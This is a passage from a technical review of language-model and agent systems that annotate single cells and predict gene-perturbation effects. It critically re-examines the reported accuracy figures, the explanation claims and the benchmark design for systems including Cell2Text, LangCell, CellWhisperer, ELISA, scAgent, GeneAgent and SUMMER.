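The average similarity was 85.6 per cent for Cell2Text with Gemma and 80.6 per cent for the linear classifier. Cell2Text has the higher average because it makes fewer errors, but its errors are further from the truth. Since correct answers score 1, the average for wrong answers alone is (85.62 − 77.83)/(100 − 77.83), or about 0.35, for Cell2Text and (80.62 − 67.26)/(100 − 67.26), or about 0.41, for the linear classifier. These figures don't support Kharouiche and colleagues' conclusion that Cell2Text's wrong answers tend to be close relatives of the right ones, which they say demonstrates a grasp of cellular relationships that simpler classifiers lack. Cell2Text's lower score on wrong answers may be partly because the cells it still gets wrong are the harder ones.

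The same pattern is stronger in a version of Cell2Text for which Kharouiche and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters in the language model. This version was more accurate than the linear classifier (70.9 against 67.3 per cent), but its average similarity was only 75.6 per cent across all answers and about 16 per cent across wrong ones.

### Ontologies in the training of LangCell and scCello

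To train LangCell, Zhao and colleagues paired 27.5 million cells with descriptions based on eight kinds of metadata, including cell type, tissue and disease. They took the wording from biomedical ontologies, so a description can define a cell type as well as name it. They used the contrastive loss above and several others. One of these trains the text encoder to process a cell and a text together and estimate the probability that they match, which gives a second score.

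LangCell classifies a cell by comparing it with a description of each candidate type and combining two scores for each match. Unlike Geneformer and scGPT, it needs no labeled examples from the new dataset. The table shows accuracy and F1, in per cent, on two blood datasets.

| Model | Labeled cells per type | First dataset: accuracy, F1 | Second dataset: accuracy, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangCell | 0 | 86.5, 89.6 | 83.9, 82.6 |
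| Geneformer | 1 | 54.0, 42.2 | 21.1, 24.7 |
| Geneformer | 9 | 88.0, 78.6 | 83.3, 74.1 |
| scGPT | 9 | 86.7, 75.8 | 85.7, 76.9 |

Without any labels, LangCell was roughly as accurate as the other two models were with nine labels per cell type, and it had a higher F1, again averaged over cell types. The results depend on the weights given to the matching and similarity scores. On the first dataset, using only the matching score lowered accuracy to 56.8 per cent. Reducing the similarity score's weight from the default 20 per cent to 5 per cent raised accuracy to 92.4 per cent but lowered F1 to 80.1.

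Blood cells are also common in LangCell's training data. A harder test used 161 cell types from Tabula Sapiens, 66 of which were absent from that data. LangCell retrieved the right descriptions more often than BioTranslator, an earlier model that links cells to text, even when BioTranslator had been trained on 48 of the 161 types.

scCello uses the relations in the Cell Ontology and no written definitions. Yuan and colleagues trained it on 22 million labeled cells, with a loss that compares each cell with others in the batch. If the cell is a T cell, then a CD4 T cell (similarity 6) should end up closer to it in the embedding space than a neuron (similarity 1). Yuan and colleagues don't push a cell away from cells whose label is a broader category of its own type, which avoids the problem with "hematopoietic cell".

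These relations allow scCello to name cell types that were absent from its training data. Yuan and colleagues compare a new cell's embedding with those of known types, then choose the unseen type whose relationships in the ontology best match the pattern of similarities. Each type they held out made up at most 0.1 per cent of the data. Accuracy was 76.8 per cent with nine candidate types and 33.5 per cent with 87. On the same 87 types, a version trained without the ontology loss reached 14.7 per cent, and guessing would give about 1 per cent. scCello's average F1 over the 87 types was only 0.15, so it identified many of them poorly.

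The ontology loss had much less effect on how well cells of the same type cluster together. On one dataset of unseen types, the clustering score was 0.786 with the loss and 0.778 without it. Across six datasets with new cell types, tissues or donors, scCello averaged 0.687, the same network trained only to classify labeled cells averaged 0.659, and Geneformer averaged 0.574. scCello's advantage over Geneformer thus seems to come mostly from the labels and less from the relations between them.

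Yuan and colleagues also used in silico deletion with scCello to look for marker genes. The size of the embedding shift identified known markers with an average AUROC of 0.743, compared with 0.461 for Geneformer and 0.702 for a standard differential expression test. They caution that deletion also picks out housekeeping genes and major regulators, which are not necessarily markers.

### Cell2Sentence and the silmitasertib experiment

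Cell2Sentence converts a cell into a "sentence" of gene names, ordered from most to fewest RNA copies, so a language model can read it without a separate network for encoding cells. A cell with nine RNA copies of CD3D, four of IL7R and two of LTB becomes "CD3D IL7R LTB". The first version was a fine-tuned GPT-2, according to the survey *Transformer-based Single-Cell Language Model* (2024), and later versions use larger models. After fine-tuning, the language model can classify these sentences or write new ones for a requested cell type.

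Cell2Sentence converts a generated sentence back into expression levels with a linear regression on the logarithm of each gene's rank, as *Benchmarking Recent Single-Cell Synthetic Data Generation Methods on the OneK1K Dataset* (2026) describes. If the fitted line is 3 − log₁₀(rank), the genes at ranks 1, 10 and 100 get values of 3, 2 and 1. Palayew and colleagues cite the accuracy of this regression as evidence that the conversion loses little information. It can still lose some detail, because many genes in a cell have the same count, often a single RNA molecule, and the data don't determine their order. A gene's position in the list may also affect how much the model relies on it, as the LRP study suggested.

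Cell2Sentence also needs a lot of computation, because the language model must process every cell separately. The OneK1K benchmark did not include a full-scale run, which would have taken several weeks on one graphics processor. In *CellVerse* (2025), a set of questions about cell types, drug responses and perturbations, the Pythia version of Cell2Sentence failed on every kind of task, while general language models such as GPT and DeepSeek showed some basic ability. This suggests that fine-tuning on cell sentences doesn't guarantee that a model can answer biological questions, although a small model can also fail because the questions are formatted differently from its training data.

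The best-known result comes from an experiment that Google and Yale University announced in October 2025. They used a 27-billion-parameter version of C2S-Scale, the successor to Cell2Sentence, to simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs. They wanted a drug that would increase antigen presentation, the display of protein fragments by which immune cells recognise a tumour, but only when a low level of the immune signal interferon was present. One of the drugs the model predicted would do this was silmitasertib, which inhibits the enzyme CK2. In laboratory tests on human neuroendocrine cells, which were not in the training data, silmitasertib alone had no effect and a low dose of interferon alone had a modest one. Together they increased antigen presentation by about 50 per cent.

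Like the TEAD4 experiment with Geneformer, this experiment tested a model's prediction by intervening in living cells, and it confirmed that silmitasertib's effect depends on interferon. One correct prediction doesn't show how often C2S-Scale is right, or how the model arrived at that prediction, because many different computations could have produced it.

### Where the sentences come from

A generated description can be accurate without explaining anything about the prediction. Cell2Text was trained on descriptions that always pair a cell type with its ontology definition. Once it has written "T cell", it can reproduce the definition from its training data, which adds no information about this particular cell. The statement about pathways should depend more on the cell, but in about 58 per cent of cases at least one of the two pathways is wrong, and the model describes a wrong pathway as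 fluently as a right one. Some of the correct answers may also follow from the cell type alone. A simple baseline would be to predict the most common pair of pathways for each cell's type.

CellWhisperer's chat model has a more serious problem with its training data. Schaefer and colleagues adapted the language model Mistral 7B with 106,610 conversations, most of which GPT-4 and Mixtral had written. The supplement to *Multimodal learning enables chat-based exploration of single-cell data* (2025) contains the prompts. For the more complex conversations, Schaefer and colleagues gave GPT-4 the sample's description, its 50 top genes and its 50 most active gene sets. They instructed it to sound as if it had examined the cells directly, and to use phrases such as "it seems" and "likely".

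GPT-4 therefore already had the information, for example, that a sample was a kidney tumour when it described what the expression profile suggested. From such answers, the chat model can learn to present a conclusion as an inference from certain genes, whether or not those genes led to it. The cautious wording doesn't indicate how likely the answer is to be correct.

The supplement's example shows how a language model's general knowledge can enter these texts. GPT-4's answer about the kidney tumour mentions high expression of the collagen genes COL3A1, COL1A2 and COL1A1. The first two are in the prompt's list of top genes, but COL1A1 is not. COL1A1 and COL1A2 encode parts of the same protein, so GPT-4 probably added COL1A1 from its general knowledge. COL1A1 may well be highly expressed in the sample, but the input gave no evidence of that.

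In the web tool, a hidden prompt also gives the chat model the names of the top 50 genes, so the model can mention expressed genes by copying them from the list. Schaefer and colleagues checked one conversation by confirming that the cells expressed the genes the model named, but this test is easy to pass with the list in the prompt. They also report that the chat model's output sometimes includes made-up details about donors, such as describing T cells as coming from an 85-year-old man. They attribute this to the many donor descriptions in the training data.

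### Changing the expression input

One way to find out whether a description depends on the cell is to change the expression data and see if the text changes. Schaefer and colleagues did something close to this with 200 question-and-answer pairs that they had kept out of training. They combined each pair with the matching expression profile and then with 30 profiles from other samples, and calculated the perplexity of the answer each time. Perplexity is

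exp(−(1/n) Σₖ log pₖ)

where pₖ is the probability that the model gives to the k-th of the answer's n tokens. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4. If a different profile lowers the probabilities to 0.25 and 0.0625, the perplexity rises to 8, which means that the answer fits the second profile less well.

They found a 90 per cent preference for the matching profile, compared with about 50 per cent expected if the model ignored the profile. This is good evidence that the expression data affect the chat model's output. But replacing the whole profile usually changes the tissue or cell type as well, so a few words such as "kidney" could account for the difference in perplexity. The test also scored existing answers, so it doesn't show how newly generated text would change.

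A more specific test would change one aspect of the cell at a time. For example, one could lower the expression of the interferon-response genes in a T cell's profile and generate several new descriptions. Statements about interferon should disappear, while "T cell" should remain. As a matched control, one could lower the expression of the same number of equally expressed genes outside the pathway. With CellWhisperer's web tool, it would also be worth changing the profile and the gene list separately to see which of them affects the text.

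Another approach uses text inside a model whose predictions can be traced to genes. *Language as the Interface* (Shen, Gao and Lei, 2026) presents LangPatch, which predicts a neuron's electrical behavior from its gene expression. LangPatch represents a cell as a weighted average of slightly adjusted GenePT vectors and aligns it with a written list of the neuron's electrical measurements, using the same kind of contrastive loss as CellWhisperer. Replacing the text vectors on both sides with numerical encoders lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured properties from 0.521 to 0.419 in mouse visual cortex, so the text improves the predictions. Because the cell's representation is linear in expression, Shen and colleagues could attribute each electrical property to specific genes. These included known markers of cell types and, less consistently, genes for ion channels, the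 proteins that carry a neuron's electrical currents.

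## Agents that annotate cells and explain their answers

CellWhisperer and Cell2Text generate text from a cell's embeddings. Agents instead leave the calculations to separate tools and write up the results. The developer can log each step, which is one reason why Dip and colleagues rate agents so highly for explainability. But an agent can offer three quite different things as an explanation:

- **A record of tool calls** lists what the agent ran, on which inputs, and what each tool returned.
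- **Evidence about the biology** consists of measurements or database entries that bear on the answer, such as a gene's expression in the cells in question.
- **The internal reasons for a foundation model's output** are the inputs and components that caused it, such as the genes whose removal would shift a cell's embedding.

An agent may keep a complete record of its work and still reach a wrong conclusion about the cell. It may also cite good evidence that a cell is a T cell, but scGPT may not have relied on that evidence.

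### How ELISA answers a query

*ELISA* (Coser, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about single-cell datasets. The agent uses cell clusters that the original studies had already labeled, rather than labeling cells itself. It stores expression statistics, Gene Ontology and Reactome terms, and embeddings for each cluster.

Coser traces one query through the system: "HLA-E NKG2A immune checkpoint and CD8 T cell inhibition in CF". CF is cystic fibrosis, and NKG2A is a receptor that restrains killer T cells and natural killer (NK) cells when it binds HLA-E on another cell. ELISA handles the query in four steps:

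1. Fixed rules classify the query by counting the words that are gene symbols. If at least 60 per cent are, ELISA scores the clusters by their marker genes. If at least 20 per cent are genes and 20 per cent are ordinary biological words, it combines gene scoring with a text search. Otherwise it uses the text search alone. Of the 11 words here, only HLA-E is an official gene symbol (NKG2A and CD8 are protein names), so the text search applies.
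2. BioBERT encodes the query and compares it with a description of each cluster, made up of the cluster's name, marker genes, and ontology and pathway terms. A cluster gets a bonus if its name or a synonym occurs in the query. The top results are cytotoxic T cells (0.684), CD4 helper T cells (0.625) and NK cells (0.602).
3. Other tools analyze the clusters. One gives the pair HLA-E and KLRD1, a gene for part of the receptor, a score of 0.688. Another returns expression differences for the genes involved.
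4. A small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, receives these results and writes a summary. Its instructions forbid outside literature and causal claims. It describes the interaction as marked by higher expression of HLA-E and KLRC1, the gene for NKG2A.

Each step returns a number, so a reader can check the chain, and the expression differences look wrong. Coser presents them as differences between patients and healthy controls, with a value of +5.07 on a log₂ scale, or about 34-fold, for KLRD1 in NK cells. But according to the methods section, the stored statistics compare each cluster with the other cells in the dataset, and the comparison tool reports these statistics for clusters in which most cells come from one condition. KLRD1 is a standard marker of NK cells, so a 34-fold difference would be unremarkable between NK cells and other cells, but very surprising between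 patients' NK cells and those of healthy people. If the numbers do come from the stored statistics, they don't show that cystic fibrosis changes the expression of these genes, and a language model that receives them with the wrong label will repeat the mistake.

The interaction score is also easy to misread. It multiplies the share of cells expressing one gene in the first cluster by the share expressing the other gene in the second. If 86 per cent of cells in one cluster express HLA-E and 80 per cent in another express KLRD1, the score is 0.86 × 0.80 = 0.688, whether or not the cells ever come into contact. ELISA also reports a match between HLA-E and KLRC2, which encodes a related receptor that activates the cell instead of inhibiting it, and the score can't distinguish the two effects.

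### Gene scoring and rank fusion

Coser's test queries include the same topic as a list of genes: HLA-E, KLRC1, KLRD1, CD8A and CD8B. For such a list, ELISA scores each gene in each cluster as

(0.5 + |log₂ FC|) × (0.3 + max(p_in − p_out, 0))

where FC is the ratio of the gene's expression in the cluster to its expression elsewhere, and p_in and p_out are the shares of cells that express it inside and outside the cluster. The score rises by 30 per cent if more than half of the cluster's cells express the gene. ELISA then adds up the scores and lowers the total if some of the genes are missing from the cluster's statistics.

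If 80 per cent of NK cells and 10 per cent of other cells express KLRD1, a log₂ difference of 5.07 gives a score of 5.57 × 1.0 × 1.3 ≈ 7.2. However, the formula ignores the sign of the difference, so a cluster can gain points for lacking a gene in the query. A gene with a log₂ difference of −5 that no cell in the cluster expresses still scores 5.5 × 0.3 = 1.65. A gene with a difference of +1 that 40 per cent of the cluster and 20 per cent of other cells express scores only 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

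For mixed queries, ELISA runs the text search and gene scoring separately and combines the two rankings by reciprocal rank fusion:

RRF(d) = Σ_r w_r / (k + rank_r(d) + 1)

Here d is a cluster, r is one of the two rankings, w_r is that ranking's weight, and k is 60. Ranks start at 0, so the top cluster in a ranking receives 1/61. The example below combines the text ranking from Coser's query with an invented gene ranking.

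| Cluster | Place in text search | Place in gene scoring | Equal weights | Gene scoring weighted 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cytotoxic T cells | 1 | 2 | 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.0325 | 1/61 + 3/62 = 0.0648 |
| CD4 helper T cells | 2 | 3 | 1/62 + 1/63 = 0.0320 | 1/62 + 3/63 = 0.0637 |
| NK cells | 3 | 1 | 1/63 + 1/61 = 0.0323 | 1/63 + 3/61 = 0.0651 |

Cytotoxic T cells rank first with the equal weights ELISA uses for mixed queries, while NK cells rank first with the 3-to-1 weighting it uses for queries that consist mainly of genes. Fusion can combine scores on different scales, but it discards the margins between them. A cluster that ranks first in the text search by a narrow margin gets the same 1/61 as one that ranks first by a wide margin, so the fused score doesn't measure the strength of the evidence.

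Neither ranking uses scGPT's embeddings, so the benchmark results can't show whether scGPT helps. Coser describes ELISA as combining scGPT with BioBERT and calls one of the tested modes "scGPT", but that mode is the gene scoring described above, which needs only ordinary expression statistics. The abstract of a workshop version of *ELISA* describes a different design, whose hybrid mode combines the query with scGPT embeddings.

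### Retrieval compared with CellWhisperer

Coser tested ELISA on six public datasets, using 50 text queries and 50 gene lists for each dataset. The queries and expected clusters were based on the original studies. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct cluster always comes first and 0.5 if the first correct cluster is always second. Some values are calculated from the average differences Coser reports.

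| Method | Queries in words | Lists of genes |
|---|---|---|
| ELISA, both methods combined | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| CellWhisperer | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Random order | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The combined version of ELISA used the correct answers to order its results, which a user couldn't do. For each query, Coser checked whether text search or gene scoring found more of the correct clusters in its top five, put that method's results first and appended any new clusters from the other. The results in the first row are therefore closer to an upper limit than to the performance of the automatic classifier. Text search and gene scoring also beat CellWhisperer when used separately, so ELISA's lead doesn't depend entirely on this ordering.

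A more basic difference is that ELISA searches descriptions that include the cell types assigned by the original researchers, whereas CellWhisperer compares the query with expression profiles. For a query about ciliated cells, ELISA can match the word "ciliated" in a cluster's name, while CellWhisperer has to identify the cells from their expression profiles. The keyword search, which used the same descriptions as ELISA, also did better than CellWhisperer. Across all retrieval measures, ELISA's text search was not significantly better than the keyword search (p = 0.16), so most of its success on text queries probably comes from the descriptions rather than BioBERT.

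When the query was a list of genes, CellWhisperer's ranking was little better than a random order. Schaefer and colleagues trained it on sentences about samples, and its text encoder processes gene names as words without looking up their expression. The result is a good reason to use gene scoring for this kind of query, but it is weak evidence about how well CellWhisperer represents cells.

### Agreement with the original studies

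Coser also compared ELISA's reports with the findings of the studies that produced the data. The composite score in the last column averages four measures: the shares of key genes, pathways and cell–cell interactions that ELISA recovered, and an expert's rating of how well the report covered the study's main themes. Pathways are not in the table because ELISA recovered all 83.

| Dataset | Clusters | Key genes | Interactions | Themes | Composite |
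|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cystic fibrosis airways | 30 | 36 of 45 | 1 of 5 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Neuroblastoma | 11 | 173 of 206 | 10 of 10 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Immunotherapy in nine cancers | 31 | 133 of 172 | 10 of 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Healthy breast | 8 | 170 of 177 | 8 of 10 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Fetal lung organoids | 5 | 97 of 97 | 2 of 5 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| First-trimester brain | 28 | 107 of 126 | 14 of 14 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

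Coser reports a mean composite of 0.88 in the results and 0.90 in the abstract, but some of the criteria are very easy to meet. A pathway counts as recovered if its score is above zero in at least one suitable cluster. The score is the average share of cells that express the pathway's genes, so almost any pathway with three detected genes will pass. An interaction counts even if ELISA assigns it to the wrong cell types. Coser had also added interactions relevant to cystic fibrosis, neuroblastoma and immunotherapy to the database that ELISA searches. A matched control would score each report against a different study's findings. If the neuroblastoma report also recovered most of the breast study's pathways, the perfect score would mean very little.

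The theme rating is the only one of the four measures that directly assesses the language model's text. It tests whether the report reaches the same conclusions as the study, not whether each sentence follows from the results the model received. Coser acknowledges that the model retains general knowledge from its training, so it could state a correct conclusion about, say, interferon in cystic fibrosis without support from the data.

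ELISA's reports also contain six candidate discoveries that, according to Coser, the original studies did not emphasise. Most are probably close to what the studies had already reported, because Coser wrote the test queries from the studies, and the genes in five of the six candidates appear in the queries for the same dataset. The exception is a pair of genes in lung cells, TRIM21 and TRIM65. One of the five is an interaction between the genes CALR and LRP1 in cystic fibrosis. A test query for that dataset asks about this interaction, and the paper also counts it among the study's partly recovered findings.

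### What scAgent explains

Unlike ELISA, which starts from labeled clusters, *scAgent* (Mao, Mi and colleagues, 2025) assigns the labels itself. It combines scGPT with DeepSeek-R1, a large language model that plans the analysis. When a user submits a bone marrow cell, for example, the language model identifies the request and the tissue, and scAgent loads a small set of extra scGPT parameters trained on that tissue. Another tool measures how close the cell's embedding is to those of known cells. If the cell clearly belongs to a known type, a classifier on top of scGPT assigns the label.

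The language model decides only the difficult cases. Its prompt contains the results of searches in two databases of embeddings, one from the original scGPT and one from the fine-tuned version. The results include the types of the ten nearest cells and their distances. The language model must return three fields: whether the cell is new, its type and an explanation.

In the prompt's worked example, the ten nearest cells in the fine-tuned database are all T cells, but the average distance to the ten nearest cells in the other database is 27.876. The sample answer is that the cell is new, because this distance exceeds a threshold of 25 and the T cells in the fine-tuned database can't outweigh it. Dip and colleagues credit this explanation with extending interpretability. It includes distances and a threshold but no genes, and gives no reason why scGPT placed the cell where it did. The user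 may not see it, because the template for the final reply contains only the label and an offer of further help.

Mao and colleagues evaluated scAgent's labels but not its explanations. On a test set drawn from a million cells covering 162 types and 35 tissues, scAgent had an average F1 of 89.3 per cent, almost 7 percentage points above the next-best method. In kidney cancer data, it recognised 92.6 per cent of abnormal cells as unknown, while three standard methods recognised at most 10.1 per cent. The F1 score mostly reflects the fine-tuned scGPT. The recognition of unknown cells could depend on the language model, but they didn't compare scAgent with a program that applies the cut-off of 25 to the same distances. If such a program did equally well, the language model's reasoning would have added nothing to the decision.

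scAgent also stores its queries and the sequence of tools it ran, mainly to help plan later analyses. The history could show that scAgent loaded the kidney parameters for a liver cell, which would be a useful thing to know. To find out whether the written explanation matches how the language model reached its decision, one would need separate tests, such as changing the distances in the prompt and checking whether the decision changes accordingly.

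### GeneAgent's checks against databases

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GeneAgent*, address a different weakness of written explanations, namely false statements about genes. GeneAgent receives a set of genes and has to name the biological process they share. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 proposes a name and writes a few paragraphs on what the genes do.
2. GeneAgent turns the name into short claims, for example that ERBB2, KRAS and four other genes take part in a certain kind of signaling. It looks up the genes in curated databases and classifies each claim as supported, partially supported or refuted.
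3. It revises the name and the text, then checks the claims in the revised text in the same way.
4. It uses both sets of results to write the final version.

GeneAgent can check its answers against 18 databases, unlike systems in which a language model checks its own answer from memory. Across 1,106 gene sets, it produced 15,903 claims and could check nearly all of them. It found support for 84 per cent, partial support for 1 per cent and evidence against 8 per cent, and returned no clear decision for the other 7 per cent. At least one claim lacked full support in 794 of the gene sets, and GeneAgent revised its answer for 703 of these.

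These figures measure how often GeneAgent objected, not how often its objections were correct. Wang and colleagues had people review 132 decisions from ten gene sets, and the reviewers judged 92 per cent correct. But they were asked whether each decision followed from the evidence GeneAgent had retrieved. A correct claim can still fail the check if the databases don't cover it. According to Wang and colleagues, the two main causes of poor results are that GeneAgent rejects accurate names and that it approves wrong ones after consulting an unsuitable database.

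The effect on the final names was positive but modest. Wang and colleagues compared them with the reference names using a biomedical text encoder:

| Source of gene sets | Number of sets | GPT-4 alone | GeneAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology | 1,000 | 0.689 | 0.705 |
| Cancer protein networks (NeST) | 50 | 0.708 | 0.761 |
| Molecular signatures (MSigDB) | 56 | 0.722 | 0.736 |

The difference was larger among the highest scores, with 170 of GeneAgent's names scoring above 0.9, compared with 104 of GPT-4's. When testing the 1,000 sets from the Gene Ontology, Wang and colleagues blocked the tool that searches it so that GeneAgent couldn't look up the answers. GeneAgent may still have had access to some of them, because it could consult NCBI Gene, whose summaries can contain the answers, as in GenePT's case.

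A second test suggests a much greater reduction in errors, but it is partly circular. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to list processes for the MSigDB gene sets and counted how many exactly matched terms that the enrichment tool g:Profiler found significant. Without any information about the genes, 56.0 per cent matched, compared with 80.7 per cent when GPT-4 also received GeneAgent's verification reports. However, GeneAgent uses g:Profiler to help write those reports, and for these gene sets they had blocked only a different database. GPT-4 could therefore have copied some of the correct terms from the reports. The test shows that GPT-4 makes good use of the evidence it receives, but it doesn't measure how many false statements the checks would prevent when the answers are not in the reports.

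*CellTypeAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks the cell types proposed by a language model against a database, and reports higher accuracy than existing methods on nine datasets with 303 cell types. These checks are useful to biologists because a database citation is much easier to verify than a fluent paragraph, but they don't show why the model proposed a name. For example, a claim about KRAS can be true and well supported even if GPT-4 would have given the same answer without KRAS in the gene list.

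### Why none of these agents can explain an embedding

ELISA, scAgent and GeneAgent each provide some kind of record and evidence, but none shows what inside a foundation model led to its output.

| Agent | Record of tool calls | Evidence about the biology | Internal reasons for a foundation model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELISA | Scores from each step | Expression statistics, pathway scores and interaction scores | None |
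| scAgent | Stored history of queries and tools | Similarity to labeled cells, without genes | None |
| GeneAgent | Verification reports | Database entries for individual claims | None; it uses no model of cells |

Coser states that ELISA is interpretable because users can trace a result to its source, not because it looks inside the language model. It doesn't look inside scGPT either, since even a version of ELISA that searched scGPT embeddings would pass on only the clusters it found and their scores.

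Suppose scGPT places a cell close to stored T cells. It might do so because the cell expresses the T cell gene CD3D, or because the cell and its neighbours come from the same batch. An agent like scAgent would give its language model the same ten labels and distances in both cases, so the explanation could not depend on the real reason. The language model could still write that the cell resembles T cells because of CD3D, and this might be true, but it would be drawing on general knowledge about T cells. A more capable language model would have the same problem, since its input would still lack the necessary information.

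The agent would need a tool that tests the foundation model, for example by deleting CD3D in silico or applying LRP to the classifier's score. The agent's explanation would then rest on a measurement of the model, but it would also have to report the controls this measurement needs, such as a correction for gene frequency.

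## Language models that explain the effects of gene perturbations

GeneAgent checks a language model's statements about genes against databases. Perturb-seq offers a stricter check of statements about gene knockdowns. If a language model predicts that knocking down gene X raises expression of gene Z, the experiment shows whether it does. The model will usually also give a reason, such as a pathway from X to Z, but the experiment doesn't show whether that pathway is real or whether the prediction depended on it.

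### From Perturb-seq to questions

Wu, Littman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualizing biological perturbation experiments through language*, turned CRISPRi experiments in four cell lines (K562, RPE1, HepG2 and Jurkat) into a benchmark called PerturbQA. They built the questions in four steps:

1. For each knockdown, compare every gene's expression in the perturbed cells with its expression in control cells, and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
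2. Keep up to 20 of the most significant genes as "changed" and sample 100 genes without a detectable change. Leave out the doubtful cases in between.
3. Ask whether the knockdown changes the gene and, if it does, whether the gene goes up or down.
4. Reserve about a quarter of the knockdowns in each cell line for testing.

In the K562 test set, only 13 per cent of the 23,212 gene pairs show a change, so a model that always predicts no change is right 87 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate an AUROC for each responding gene and average the results.

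Suppose gene S changes after nine of ten knockdowns and gene T after one of ten. A method that gives S a score of 0.9 and T a score of 0.1 for every knockdown has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 questions, although it ignores which gene was knocked down. Its scores for each gene are all tied, so its per-gene AUROC is 0.5. The per-gene AUROC measures only what a method adds to a gene's general tendency to change, and Geneformer's attention weights failed this test.

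### What SUMMER gives the language model

Wu and colleagues also developed a method called SUMMER, for "summarize, retrieve and answer". First, a large version of the language model Llama 3 uses UniProt, the Gene Ontology, Reactome, STRING and other databases to write two summaries of each gene. One covers the likely effects of knocking the gene down, and the other what might alter its expression.

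SUMMER then retrieves up to 15 measured outcomes from the training knockdowns. It prioritises gene pairs in which one or both genes resemble those in the question. It measures resemblance by how many neighbours the genes share in a knowledge graph, a network of recorded relations between genes, pathways and other entities. Finally, a smaller Llama 3 receives the summaries and outcomes, works through five guiding questions and answers "yes", "no" or "insufficient evidence". Wu and colleagues average three runs.

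The table shows the range of per-gene AUROCs over the four cell lines.

| Method | Does the gene change? | Up or down? |
|---|---|---|
| SUMMER | 0.58–0.61 | 0.62–0.66 |
| Average of the retrieved outcomes, without a language model | 0.55–0.58 | 0.50 |
| GenePT's gene vectors with logistic regression | 0.54–0.57 | 0.53–0.58 |
| Graph network trained on the same knowledge graph | 0.55–0.57 | 0.58–0.64 |
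| GEARS | 0.48–0.54 | 0.51–0.64 |
| scGPT, fine-tuned | 0.48–0.52 | 0.48–0.53 |
| Language model without retrieved outcomes | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.53 |

SUMMER matched or beat every other method in seven of these eight comparisons, but its scores are low. On the first question, most of its advantage over guessing comes from the retrieved outcomes. Averaging those outcomes without biological reasoning scored at most 0.06 lower than SUMMER, and did just as well in RPE1. In a fifth test, on whole sets of genes, averaging scored 0.64 and SUMMER scored 0.61.

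The language model seems to contribute more to predicting the direction, but the plain average is a poor comparison there. The average scored exactly 0.50 in every cell line, with no variation between runs, so it may have returned the same value for every question. *Progressive Multi-Agent Reasoning for Biological Perturbation Prediction* (2026) describes a later method that divides the reasoning among several agents. This method scored 0.60 to 0.68 on direction, slightly above SUMMER in three cell lines and below it in RPE1.

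Wu and colleagues read 300 of SUMMER's answers and often found causes and effects reversed. For example, if A is related to C, and C acts on B, knocking down B should not affect A through C, but the language model predicted that it would. *MechPert* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely source of such errors: a language model associates two genes that often appear in the same papers, whichever one regulates the other. *MechPert* asks several agents to propose regulators with an explicit direction and keeps the proposals they agree on. With 50 measured perturbations to learn from, this improved the correlation with the experimental results by up to 10.5 per cent over similarity-based methods.

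### One question from prompt to verdict

Wu and colleagues print one answer in full. The question is whether knocking down AARS2 in K562 cells changes AAK1 expression. AARS2 encodes an enzyme that attaches the amino acid alanine to transfer RNA in mitochondria. AAK1 helps regulate endocytosis, the process by which cells take in material from outside. The prompt describes both genes and lists measured outcomes, such as "Knockdown of MTIF2 does not impact SPHK1".

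The guiding questions are which knocked-down genes resemble AARS2, what changed after those knockdowns, which responding genes resemble AAK1, and what alters those genes. The last question calls for a verdict on whether knocking down AARS2 affects AAK1, with an instruction to expect an effect if the same genes or pathways appear in the answers for both genes. The language model picks three enzymes similar to AARS2, finds that knocking them down changed none of the listed genes, and answers "no".

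| Part of the answer | What the experiment can test |
|---|---|
| AARS2 works on transfer RNA in mitochondria | Nothing; this comes from databases |
| Knocking down the similar gene NARS2 did not change NECAP2 | The whole statement, but the outcome printed for NARS2 concerns REPS1 |
| Knocking down AARS2 did not change SPHK1 or PTCD1 | The whole statement, but the printed outcomes are for knockdowns of MTIF2 and CLPX |
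| AAK1 resembles NECAP2 because both take part in endocytosis | Nothing directly |
| Knocking down AARS2 does not change AAK1 | The whole statement, and the only part that PerturbQA scores |

In the third row, the language model makes a serious error by attributing to AARS2 what the prompt reports for other genes. The same sentence also lists AAK1 among the genes that AARS2 has been shown not to affect. This presents the answer to the question as an observation, although the effects of knocking down AARS2 are supposed to be unknown. Wu and colleagues don't state whether "no" is correct for this pair. If it is, the answer gets full credit despite the invented evidence.

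A model can also predict the correct direction of change for the wrong reason. Suppose it predicts that knocking down X raises Z, and explains that X activates W, which inhibits Z. Z might instead rise because losing X stresses the cell. Both explanations predict the same result, but an experimenter could test them by knocking down X while holding W at its normal level. If Z still rose, the route through W would not be necessary. PerturbQA contains only single-gene perturbations, so it can't be used to distinguish the two explanations this way.

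*PerturbAgent* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that analyzes perturbation data, predicts effects and writes biological summaries with citations. It reports high task completion and also assesses biological validity. But as with GeneAgent's database checks, a cited biological relationship can be real without having influenced the prediction or caused the change in the cells under study.

### Using a model's predictions as training feedback

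SUMMER uses a language model without further training. *rbio1* (Istrate, Milletari and colleagues, 2025) trains one specifically for these questions by reinforcement learning. The language model writes several answers to each question, with their reasoning. A "verifier" gives each answer a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. The verifier can be the experimental result, but *rbio1* also uses the predictions of another biological model to reduce the need for experiments.

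Suppose this second model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. An answer of "yes" then earns 0.8 and "no" earns 0.2. If the language model writes three answers of "yes" and one of "no", the average reward is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The training signal for each answer is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation:

(0.8 − 0.65)/0.3 = 0.5 for "yes", and (0.2 − 0.65)/0.3 = −1.5 for "no"

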